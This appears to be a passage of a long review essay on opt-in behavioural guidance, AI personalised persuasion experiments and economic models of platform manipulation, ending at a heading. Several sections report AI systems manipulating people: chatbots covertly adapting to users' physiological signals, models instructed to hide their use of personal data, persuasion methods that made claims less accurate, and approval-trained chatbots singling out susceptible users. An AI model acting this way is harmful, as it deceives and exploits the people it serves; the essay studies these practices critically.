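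Many people don't want such tools because they don't think they have a problem. In the phone study, 42 percent said they used their phone the right amount. Others may underestimate their problem. People in the control group repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the six apps, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average. In the Philippines, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients to choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open the locked account, as the theory of present bias predicts. The pattern for men was similar but too weak to be sure of.

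There are also good reasons to refuse a lock. If Carol's boiler breaks, she needs the money, and the bank's rules for emergencies may not cover boilers. Allcott and colleagues suggest a delay as a compromise. A person who reaches her limit on Instagram can have more time after waiting two minutes, by which point the temptation may have passed. She can still use the app if she needs to send a message. The researchers are analysing the different delays separately, and how long a delay works best is still unknown.

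What people say they want can also mislead designers. Before the savings trial, focus groups asked for automatic transfers into the locked account. Only 2 of the 202 clients signed up for them, and many said they didn't use their main account regularly enough. Carol's payday transfer makes sense for someone with a monthly salary, but a market trader with irregular income may have no suitable day for it.

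### Saving the next pay rise

*Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a gentler way to counter present bias, in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to their pension. Joining doesn't reduce their current pay, and they can leave at any time. According to Ashraf and colleagues, those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their income to 13.6 percent over 40 months. This looks much better than any of the other results, but employees were not randomly assigned to the plan, so those who joined may have been the ones most ready to save.

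Many employers now raise retirement contributions automatically unless the employee objects. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both, comparing about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment alone raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income, and automatic increases added only 0.2 percent.

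The effect shrank for several reasons. Employees hired before automatic enrolment raised their own contributions faster than those enrolled automatically, which closed much of the gap. Many people refused the increases. In a larger set of 21 firms, 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Others changed jobs before their employer's contributions fully belonged to them, and people who left a job withdrew, on average, 42 percent of their pension balance in cash. Averaged over the nine firms, the effect is 2.6 percent of income in a simple estimate from the first year of employment, but 0.6 percent when all these factors are included.

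Choi and colleagues studied only nine firms, and firms that use the pension manager Vanguard report higher acceptance, around 60 percent. Automatic increases also aren't opt-in guidance, because the employer chooses the goal and employees who don't want it have to opt out. But the same leaks could affect any savings app. If Carol's app counts only the money going into her savings account, it can report a successful year even though she took half of it out in March and ran up an overdraft in June.

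### Fifty-four programmes for the gym

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger trial, with 61,293 members of the American chain 24 Hour Fitness. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes, and the researchers assigned members to them at random. 24 Hour Fitness advertised the scheme as free and non-profit, and only members who signed up took part.

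The simpler programmes asked members to plan their workouts, sent a text message half an hour before each one, and paid about 22 cents in Amazon points per visit. CBS News reports that this raised visits by 9 percent. The most successful programme added about 9 cents for coming back after a missed workout. This is close to what defenders of guidance have in mind, since the programme used the gym's entry records to respond when a member missed a workout.

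Of the programmes, 45 percent raised weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 percent. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, converts this to 0.14 to 0.40 extra visits a week, on top of an average of 1.48. Even the best programme therefore added only about one visit every two and a half weeks. Collins also notes that each programme had only about a thousand members, too few to rank the programmes reliably. The top programme, the bonus for coming back, measurably outperformed fewer than half of the others, so it may not be the best of the 54.

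Only 8 percent of the programmes measurably changed behaviour after the four weeks ended. Among those that had worked during that period, Milkman and colleagues found some carry-over, proportionally similar to that in earlier studies. A member who wants to exercise for years would presumably have to keep receiving the messages and points, and the trial can't show whether she would still respond to them in the second year.

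Some of the messages were also misleading. One programme asked members to guess what share of Americans had exercised at least three times a week in 2016, and then told them 73 percent. Another asked the same question but offered only answers between 35 and 44 percent. Collins remarks that nobody seems to have had qualms about the deception. The figures may have come from surveys that defined exercise differently, but a member who saw one had no reason to suspect that the other existed. The members had asked for help, and the scientists meant well and took no money from the gym, but these conditions evidently don't guarantee that guidance will use honest methods.

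Reminders can also fail altogether. *Digital Nudges Among New Gym Members* reports that WhatsApp prompts didn't raise weekly visits. People with stronger exercise habits and more confidence came more often, but going to the gym may have produced both. The researchers recommend testing prompts that take account of each person's goals, attendance and obstacles.

### How much the personal data add

That recommendation assumes personal data would make the prompts better. To test this, a researcher needs at least three groups. Suppose people with no guidance save 120 pounds a month, people who get the same reminder every payday save 150, and people who get reminders timed by their own spending records save 155. The company could truthfully advertise that its personalised reminders add 35 pounds a month, but the payday reminder adds 30 without using spending records.

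The trials above don't make this comparison. Allcott and colleagues compared limits with no limits, and Ashraf and colleagues compared a locked account with a marketing visit or with nothing. The gym researchers varied the messages and rewards. Even research on AI persuasion has seldom included personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders, only one of which used personalised messages.

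In a Durham University doctoral thesis, *Goal Strength in Consumer Service Settings*, Aoun (2025) asked 1,434 consumers, in three rounds, to choose content from an imagined AI service for telecommunications and entertainment. The content had four levels of personalisation, the highest of which matched people's own life goals most closely. Aoun found that closer matches were associated with stronger goals, and concludes that the matching strengthened them.

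But the participants picked the content themselves. Someone keen to learn Spanish will choose the Spanish films and also report a strong goal, even if the films don't strengthen that goal. Aoun also looked at changes within the same person, which removes lasting differences between people. That comparison doesn't rule out that a participant felt more motivated one week and chose content accordingly. The outcome was people's rating of their own commitment multiplied by their rating of their own motivation, so the study doesn't show whether anyone did more to reach a goal.

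Aoun did randomise how the service described privacy. After a neutral description, people's goals strengthened at first but needed reinforcement later. Goals strengthened later after a negative description, once the worry had apparently faded. This is better evidence, and it suggests that what a company says about its data practices can affect how well the guidance works.

A proper test of what the data add would have to be large, because the difference between good reminders and slightly better ones is probably small. Collins calculates that about a thousand people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.32 gym visits a week. The number needed grows with the square of the precision:

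people per group ≈ 1,000 × (0.32 / difference to detect)²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 visits would take about 10,000 people in each group. A university team would struggle to recruit that many, but a company with a popular app could do so quickly. The companies that already collect personal data are therefore best able to test whether it helps, but they have little reason to publish disappointing results.

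### Who paid for the help

| Guidance | Who chose the goal | Who paid | What the provider gained if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone limits (Allcott and colleagues) | The user, who set each limit | The Sloan Foundation supported the research | No income from shorter screen time |
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | The client, who chose the purpose and the date or amount | Three American research funders supported the trial | Larger deposits for the bank |
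| Pension increases (Thaler and Benartzi; Choi and colleagues) | The employee by joining, or the employer by default | Mainly the employer, which ran the scheme | Little directly, and any matching contributions cost it more |
| Gym programmes (Milkman and colleagues) | Members signed up to exercise more, and scientists designed the programmes | Foundations, private donors and the National Institute on Aging | Perhaps more loyal members for the gym, but no commercial benefit for the scientists |

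These trials are good evidence that a system can help people toward goals they have chosen. The phone limits are the clearest example, because people set them openly, could drop them, and mostly kept them. The limits also required no hidden tactics and hardly any inference. Their effect of 22 minutes a day is modest but worth having for someone who wants to spend less time on her phone.

The trials provide much less evidence about companies that sell access to their users, because no advertiser or seller paid any of the providers to influence the advice. The Philippine bank had a commercial interest, but it gained deposits when its clients saved, which was what they wanted. A budgeting app that earns commission from restaurants would lose commission whenever Carol ate at home.

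The researchers also judged each programme by progress toward the goal itself, measured in minutes, pesos or visits. A company chooses its own measure of success, and may prefer to count how often Carol opens the app. To learn how outside money affects guidance, a study would have to randomly assign people to two versions of the same app, let sellers pay for placement in only one version, and compare how much each group had saved after a year.

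## How much a personal profile adds to persuasion

None of the trials of guidance shows how much personal data add to a reminder's effect. Persuasion researchers have come closer to measuring this, because they can show people an advertisement or a political argument, tailored to them or not, and ask a few minutes later what they think. Their results matter beyond budgeting apps, because a lender could sell Carol a loan using the same facts that an app could use to help her save.

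### From a record to a message

Personalised persuasion means fitting a message or conversation to someone's personal profile in order to change a belief or a choice. First, a company infers what the person is like from data about her. According to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, an algorithm that has 300 of a person's Facebook likes can judge her personality more accurately than her spouse can. The company then writes a message to suit what it has inferred. Copywriters could afford only a few versions of an advertisement, but a language model can write one for each reader at almost no cost. Finally, the company records how the reader responds. If Carol ignores an advertisement about low interest rates and opens one about paying for a school trip, the company adds this to her profile and mentions her children in the next advertisement.

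A lender could use that profile to choose whom to target, such as customers who run out of money before payday. It could also tailor its argument, suggesting a loan for a school trip to parents and for a flight to keen travellers. Or it could choose the timing, sending the offer on the evening when an energy bill arrives and Carol is too worried to compare rates. People who are short of cash are more likely to want a loan, so a lender that finds them will sell more even if its advertisements are no more convincing. Most experiments test only whether a tailored argument works better than another one. Very few test timing, although it is arguably the most troubling use.

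### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known early evidence comes from field experiments on Facebook with more than 3.5 million people, which Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* recounts that Matz's team predicted users' personalities, showed them advertisements tailored to their extraversion or openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and a taste for new things), and recorded differences in what people bought.

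Critics objected that Facebook hadn't assigned people to the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members of it see the advertisement, favouring those it predicts will respond. If the software happened to show the matched advertisement to keener shoppers, that advertisement would sell more even if its wording made no difference. So the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who saw it.

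*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by showing people messages in surveys. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote the messages from very short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first two studies, with 120 and 471 people, those who scored higher on openness, conscientiousness or extraversion tended to prefer the advertisements written for people like them, but agreeable people did not.

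Matching messages to people's personalities raised their ratings more consistently than the amount they would pay. In a study of 192 people, after seeing the iPhone advertisement aimed at extraverts, people were willing to pay 33 dollars more for the phone for each additional standard deviation of extraversion. Matz and colleagues then ran a stricter test in which 320 people each saw only one version of the iPhone advertisement and one of a speech about climate change. Matched messages again got higher ratings, but the researchers found no reliable difference in what people would pay or donate.

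These studies mostly compared messages that suited a person with messages written for someone else. Only the last compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers, fitting them to each of 297 people's most pronounced trait. Matz and colleagues count the result as further evidence for personalisation. They used a single trait because ChatGPT handled fuller profiles badly in early tests, adding traits one on top of another instead of combining them.

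The choice of trait also matters. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line advertisements for an invented phone and tested them on 400 people. Participants high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 after the advertisement written for them, while other participants gave it 3.71. The advertisement for people high in neuroticism, who worry easily, didn't work better on them than on others. They were slightly less keen to buy, though that difference could be chance. This result doesn't suggest that advertisers can easily exploit anxiety, but one line about a phone is a weak test.

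In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues ignored personality and used general appeals such as expert endorsement and popularity. Of 800 people, 59.1 percent preferred the AI-made advertisement to a human-made one. People had liked AI and human advertisements about equally in the first experiment. But the second experiment also used newer models and added pictures, so the general appeals may not explain the improvement.

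### GPT-4 against human debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates with 900 people, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

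When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 percent higher than against a person without it. The data are compatible with anything from 26.0 to 160.7 percent. Salvi and colleagues also express the result as 64.4 percent, which follows from the odds:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

If one compares a debate of each kind and leaves out ties, GPT-4 with the profile was the more persuasive debater 64.4 percent of the time. This isn't the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed, though later papers sometimes call it a success rate. The average advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

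This comparison changes two things at once, the debater and the profile. GPT-4 without personal information also had 21.9 percent higher odds than a human debater, a difference that could be chance. To isolate the profile, one has to compare GPT-4 with itself:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The profile raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 2.9 percent reduction to a 127.6 percent increase. Salvi and colleagues now accept that this comparison doesn't establish a benefit from personalisation, which they attribute to the small groups. They also found that GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the profile. Human debaters did no better with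 the profile than without it.

### A strong generic message

Larger experiments have compared tailored messages with generic ones from the same model. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some messages drew on between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Others drew on false facts or none. Compared with people who read no message, support rose by these amounts:

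| Message | Average rise in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the reader | 4.83 |
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Fitted to false facts | 3.12 |

The gap between the fitted and generic messages could be due to chance, and messages that used nine facts did no better than messages that used one. On sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly more persuasive, at 11.94 points against 7.29. GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, giving a churchgoing 60-year-old the argument it associated with that group. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress that they don't consider personalisation ineffective in general and expect other experiments to find advantages.

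A much larger experiment did find an effect from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the person's initial opinion and her written explanation of it. The other two also used facts such as age and party, one to train the model and the other to train software that chose among the model's possible replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than a point in any of the experiments.

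Other changes had larger effects. Asking the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of simply telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train software that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies and the software selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for openly available models, but only about 0.63 for commercial ones. Behavioural data can therefore make a company more persuasive even without a profile of the person it is talking to, because thousands of other people's reactions show what tends to persuade people in general. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

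A chatbot without a stored profile still gets information about the user from the conversation. If a user says she distrusts banks, the chatbot can address that objection immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than written messages, so there may be less for a stored profile to add.

Smaller studies give no reason to expect a much larger effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages on controversial issues weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In an experiment with 835 people in five groups, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that personalised texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. The experiment didn't include a generic persuasive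 text, so the profile could have helped or hurt a weak message. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations), but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of a profile.

### Appeals aimed at the wrong person

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave each American participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities after reading a social media post for each charity. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were written to suit the reader's age, sex, politics and religion, some were generic, and some were written for someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might get a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

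In the first study, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, while falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, readers gave 13.7 percent of the bonus to each personalised post, 11.1 percent to each generic one and 11.0 percent to each falsely personalised one. Falsely personalised posts thus raised about as much as generic ones, but they still received fewer likes. The AI posts were the same in both studies. For the second, Caffier and colleagues recruited ordinary Americans to write for people like themselves, and they think this closer match explains the gain.

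The AI's personalised posts gained nothing in perceived persuasiveness. In the second study, readers gave them 4.93 out of 7, generic ones 4.94 and falsely personalised ones 4.55. If a company's profiles were right nine times out of ten, its average would be

0.9 × 4.93 + 0.1 × 4.55 = 4.89

which is slightly worse than using no profiles at all. Real errors would usually be milder than the opposites in this experiment. Still, a company that infers traits from purchases will get some of them wrong, and tests that rely on people's own answers about themselves leave out that cost.

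### Picking the moment

The best-known example of a company detecting weak moments comes from a leaked Facebook document about insecure teenagers. According to a 2017 newspaper report, Facebook could spot their moods in real time by monitoring posts, pictures and other activity, but the company said it had never used this to target advertisements at them. Susser and colleagues imagine banks using similar methods to advertise expensive loans to people desperate for money, or drug companies using them to find people in a health crisis. The report was about what Facebook could detect, though, and a company that can spot insecure teenagers doesn't necessarily know how to sell them more.

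A small experiment from November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues), comes closer to testing the use of momentary states. In it, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements and was told to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over all four conversations, opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

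The signals may not be why the adapting chatbot was more persuasive. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, it was told to adapt its tone, and it also asked fewer questions, so it may have persuaded people by sounding more confident. In an earlier check, judges noticed adaptation to emotion almost every time when the chatbot had both the signals and the instruction, but only 15 percent of the time when it had the instruction alone. This shows that the signals changed what the chatbot wrote, but not that they reflected anyone's feelings accurately. A stricter test would give the chatbot another person's heartbeat data and see whether it persuaded just as well.

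### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored messages with different alternatives. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, the tailored message was 1.71 points more persuasive than one tailored to the wrong profile, but 1.37 points less persuasive than a generic one. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but making only one of these comparisons could lead a researcher to favour or oppose personalisation, depending on which they chose.

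| Experiment | What the profile contained | What the tailored version competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, stricter test | Extraversion or political leaning | A message written for someone else | Higher ratings, no reliable change in money offered |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | A human debater | 81.2 percent higher odds of greater agreement |
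| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | A generic message by the same AI | No detectable gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The person's opinion and reasons, sometimes with other facts | AI conversation without personalisation | 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics and religion | A generic post | No gain in one study, 2.6 percent of the bonus in the other |
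| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size during the conversation | A chatbot without signals or instructions to adapt | 1.42 points more on a seven-point scale before disclosure |

The profiles also contained different information. Age and party are poor guides to which argument will move a particular person, while a message about a hobby or a recent purchase might do better. Some traits may be useless for persuasion. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a topic with a version of GPT-5. People found the assistant more persuasive and trustworthy when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality made little or no difference, and introverts trusted an introverted assistant less. A company might therefore gain more from an assistant that agrees with Carol for several weeks and recommends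 a product once she trusts it than from one that copies her manner, though none of these short experiments tested that.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. A person can find an advertisement convincing and still not buy anything, as in Matz and colleagues' stricter test. Even the donation studies used money that participants had just received from the researchers. Overall, the evidence suggests that ordinary profiles add little to a good generic argument in a single encounter, but we can infer much less from it about a profile built from months of private conversation.

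### Small averages and large audiences

An average gain of 0.43 points doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 0.43 points, in which case almost nobody would act differently, or one person in a hundred might have moved by 43 points while everyone else stayed put. In an audience of 10 million, the second case would leave 100,000 people with a substantially different opinion. Chatbots trained on user approval have already learned to treat a similarly small group differently from the rest, the 2 percent of simulated users who were susceptible.

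Suppose a lender advertises to 10 million people, and a generic message leads 1 percent of them to borrow. If tailoring the message raises this to 1.05 percent, the lender makes 5,000 more loans, although each person's chance of borrowing has risen by only one in 2,000. When extra messages cost almost nothing, a company may find this worthwhile even if no individual could notice the effect. Whether the extra loans do harm depends on who takes them. If they go mostly to people in financial trouble, the problem is serious even though the average effect is small.

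Such calculations are uncertain. The effect may be smaller outside a study, because researchers pay participants to read messages, while many people scroll past advertisements. But a company can send more than one message, and some of the effect can last. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people talked with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and 36 to 42 percent of its effect on their opinions remained a month later.

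### Using what someone has confided

Carol has told her assistant that she works irregular shifts and finds percentages confusing, so when she asks about pensions, it explains the cost in pounds per shift. This uses her profile to persuade, but it also makes her reasons easier to see. Doctors and teachers routinely tailor explanations to people, and a generic one would serve her worse.

She has also written that she is afraid of losing her home as her mother did. An insurer that learns of this could open its advertisement with a family packing their belongings into a van. If the policy doesn't cover mortgage payments, the insurer is using her fear to sell her something irrelevant to it, which is wrong on most accounts of manipulation. The case is harder if the policy does cover them, because her fear is then a relevant reason to buy and a good adviser might well mention it. But an adviser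 acting for her would also tell her how likely she is to need the policy and whether a cheaper one would do. The insurer has picked the fact most likely to stop her from asking about either. She also shared her fear to get help with her worries, so her agreement to personalised help with saving hardly covers its use in an advertisement.

Researchers who study tailoring often hide it from their participants. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to reveal that it was using personal facts, because people rate messages lower when they realise they have been targeted, and because many real campaigns conceal it. But concealment may not be necessary, since Matz and colleagues found no detectable difference when they told participants that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*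 reports that even warnings don't remove the advantage of matched political advertisements. So a company can't easily argue that disclosing the tailoring would ruin its personalised explanations, but a general warning won't protect Carol either.

A more useful notice would say which fact about her the company used and why. "We've explained this in pounds per shift because you told us your hours vary" would probably not bother her. "We're showing you this insurance because you told us you were afraid of losing your home" might make her angry, but it would at least give her a chance to object. An influence passes Kiener's test if the company could reveal it without giving the person good reason to resent it. The explanation passes and the advertisement probably fails, even if using her fear raises sales by only a fraction of a percent.

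## When a company profits from its users' success

Defenders of opt-in guidance often argue that a company will guide people faithfully if it profits when they do well. An insurer that plays on Carol's fear of losing her home does so because it earns money when she buys the policy. If it earned money only when she was better protected, it would have no reason to keep quiet about a cheaper policy.

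A company's interests match a user's only under a fairly strict condition. Everything its assistant could do for her at a given moment must fall in the same order whether the options are ranked by how much closer each would bring her to her stated goal or by how much each would earn the company. The amounts needn't match, since a company that earns even a penny more from the better option has a reason to choose it.

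### One assistant, four sources of income

On payday, Carol's assistant could do one of four things. The invented figures below show how much she would save that month in each case, and what the company would earn if it charged a monthly subscription, took 2 percent of what she saved, sold advertising, or collected commission on loans.

| What the assistant does | Carol saves | Subscription | Fee on savings | Advertising | Loan commission |
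|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests moving money into savings | £200 | £5 | £4.00 | £0.10 | £0 |
| Does nothing | £120 | £5 | £2.40 | £0.05 | £0 |
| Shows restaurant offers | £80 | £5 | £1.60 | £1.50 | £0 |
| Recommends a loan for a holiday | £0 | £5 | £0 | £0.60 | £30 |

Only the fee on savings ranks the four actions in the same order as Carol's progress does. A company funded by advertising earns most by showing her restaurant offers, and one funded by commission earns most by recommending the loan. A company that charges a subscription earns 5 pounds whatever happens, so it has no reason that month to harm her or to spend anything on helping her.

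Many companies have more than one source of income, and the largest can outweigh the rest. If the company charged the savings fee and also took the loan commission, it would earn 4 pounds from the helpful suggestion and 30 from the loan. To earn more from the suggestion than from the loan, it would have to raise its fee above 15 percent of her savings (30 / 200), which few savers would accept. So a company can truthfully advertise that it earns more when its customers save more, and still have a much stronger reason to sell them loans.

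A fee on savings also has problems. Carol would have saved 120 pounds without any help, so the company collects 2.40 pounds for savings it didn't cause. It could charge only for the extra 80 pounds, but then somebody has to estimate what she would have saved anyway, and the company gains from a low estimate. It also has a reason to keep pushing her to save in the month when her boiler breaks, and no reason to mind if she runs up an overdraft at another bank. The fee rewards the company only for the savings it measures, which are only part of what she wants. Even a company that only wants to make its users happy can misread what they want.

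### Members who pay and stay away

Subscriptions look neutral in the table because the table covers only one month. Over a longer period, the company's income depends on how long Carol keeps paying, which may have little to do with whether she is making progress.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) reports that members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average. They therefore paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Monthly members paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a full year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about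 how much they would exercise and how promptly they would cancel if they stopped going.

A gym has to clean and repair what its members use. If each visit costs it 2 dollars, a member who comes 12 times a month leaves it with 46 of her 70 dollars, and a member who never comes leaves it with all 70. The absent member is the better customer each month, but the gym also has to consider when she will cancel:

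regular member who stays two years = 24 × 46 = 1,104 dollars

absent member who cancels after a year = 12 × 70 = 840 dollars

absent member who cancels after two years = 24 × 70 = 1,680 dollars

The gym therefore profits from its members' success only if the ones who fail notice and leave fairly soon. The study suggests many are slow to do so. It doesn't show that the clubs tried to keep anyone away. 24 Hour Fitness let scientists test 54 ways of getting its members to come more often.

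AI assistants have a similar cost structure, because every answer uses computing power. At a flat monthly price, the most profitable subscriber is one who has forgotten she subscribes. Carol may also cancel her budgeting app if she reaches her target and feels confident about managing alone.

### Products that look better than they are

A gym member can count her visits, but with many other purchases people learn only much later whether they chose well. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when a company knows more than its users about how long it will take them to find out. The model gives conditions under which Varian's optimism about such data would be right, and others under which Zuboff's pessimism would be.

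An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), sets out the details. A platform offers a user one product at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product is either good or worthless to her, and she can find out which only by using it. A good product never disappoints her. A bad one normally produces bad news at a steady rate, γ (gamma), and once she has had bad news she won't pay for it again. But some bad products are "glossy" at first, meaning that something about them hides the bad news. They may look attractive, or their costs may come late. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ (rho), and only then can the bad news arrive. The average time before the user finds out is

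1/ρ + 1/γ

The user knows that gloss exists and roughly how common it is, and she grows more confident in a product the longer it goes without disappointing her. The platform charges her exactly what she currently expects the product to be worth, so the price rises with her confidence. Her one mistake is not realising that the platform has studied people like her and knows which products will look glossy to her. She therefore never wonders why it recommended one product over another.

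The platform can use this knowledge in two ways. In what Acemoglu and colleagues call the helpfulness effect, it steers her away from a glossy product, which is certain to be bad, even if she thought the alternative slightly less promising. In the manipulation effect, it offers her the glossy product ahead of one she thought more promising, because it can count on a period without bad news in which her confidence, and therefore the price, will rise.

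A simplified example shows how ρ decides between them. Two savings tools each cost Carol 10 pounds a month. A good tool is worth 20 pounds a month to her and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all such tools are good, a quarter are bad and glossy, and a quarter are bad without any gloss. The company knows that tool A is glossy and tool B isn't, so A is certainly bad and B has a two-in-three chance of being good. A bad tool without gloss gives itself away after a month on average. To keep the arithmetic short, the price stays fixed, the company looks only 12 months ahead, and Carol leaves for good once a tool disappoints her. (In the full model, the platform offers her another product instead.)

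| What the company recommends | Average months she pays | Company earns | Result for Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool B | 8.3 | £83 | Gains £77 |
| Tool A, if gloss lasts about a week (ρ = 4 per month) | 1.25 | £12.50 | Loses £12.50 |
| Tool A, if gloss lasts about four years (ρ = 0.02 per month) | 10.9 | £109 | Loses £109 |

If the gloss lasts a week, the company recommends B, and so uses its data to save Carol from a bad tool. If the gloss lasts four years, the company recommends A, because a customer who doesn't know her tool is bad will pay for longer than one who has a one-in-three chance of finding that out within weeks. The company has the same data and the same wish to make money in both cases.

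Acemoglu and colleagues compare a platform that knows which products are glossy with one that doesn't, and prove three results. If gloss fades fast enough, the knowledge benefits both the platform and its users. If gloss lasts long enough, the platform still earns more, but users lose more than it gains. Finally, adding a product makes a user worse off if gloss lasts, she already has enough products to choose from, and they look about equally promising to her. Economists usually assume that more choice can't hurt a shopper, but more products give the platform more chances to find a glossy one. If a quarter of products are glossy, the chance that at least one is glossy rises from 44 percent with two products to 94 percent with ten.

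This is awkward for opt-in guidance because people tend to want help with things whose results come late, such as saving, borrowing and health, and in those areas a bad product can look good for years. Acemoglu and colleagues mention credit cards and subscription programmes with delayed costs.

### If users catch on

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that users never suspect the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues consider in a footnote what would happen without it. In one possible outcome, the user treats any recommendation except the product she already favoured as a sign of manipulation, so the platform can't use its data at all. That would protect Carol from tool A when its gloss lasts, but she would also lose the platform's good advice when gloss fades quickly.

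Real users probably fall somewhere between complete trust and complete suspicion. The music listeners in the experiment by Cen and colleagues adjusted to software that was learning from them, so people don't ignore this kind of learning. But knowing that a company collects data doesn't tell users which of its recommendations are bad. A suspicious Carol who can't tell them apart can only trust all of them a little less. The 2023 paper leaves open whether manipulation would fade as people get used to AI, and what a platform would do with a mixture of wary and trusting users. The paper is also purely theoretical, and ends with a call for research on how much of this manipulation happens.

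### Reputation, repeat custom and competition

A company that cheats its customers may lose them, and this is the usual reason for expecting it to behave. Roughly speaking, a bad recommendation doesn't pay if

extra profit now < chance that the user finds out × future profit from her

If recommending the loan earns the company an extra 30 pounds, and Carol is worth 100 pounds to it in future profit, its decision depends on the chance that she finds out. At 80 percent, the company expects to lose 80 pounds of future profit, so it won't recommend the loan. At 10 percent, it expects to lose only 10 pounds, so it will.

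A company has more reason to treat regular customers well, because they are worth more to it and have more chances to notice if it doesn't. Someone who buys fruit every week soon learns which shop sells it bruised. But a person may take out only one or two mortgages in her life, and by the time she understands the first, the adviser has already been paid his commission. Reputation therefore works best where customers quickly discover poor quality, but in those cases the company had little reason to cheat anyway.

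Competition might not lead Carol to the better tool. Varian told shoppers to look elsewhere, but in the example she has no reason to think that a rival's tool B is better than A. B is bad one time in three and shows it quickly, so after three months about 32 percent of the honest company's customers would have discovered that their tool was bad. With gloss that lasts four years, only 4 percent of the other company's customers would have. Customer reviews from those months would favour the company that sold everyone a worthless tool. Competition would probably still lower the price, because in the model a single platform charges the user everything she expects the product to be worth. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the effect of competition on manipulation to later research.

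### ChatGPT's advertisements

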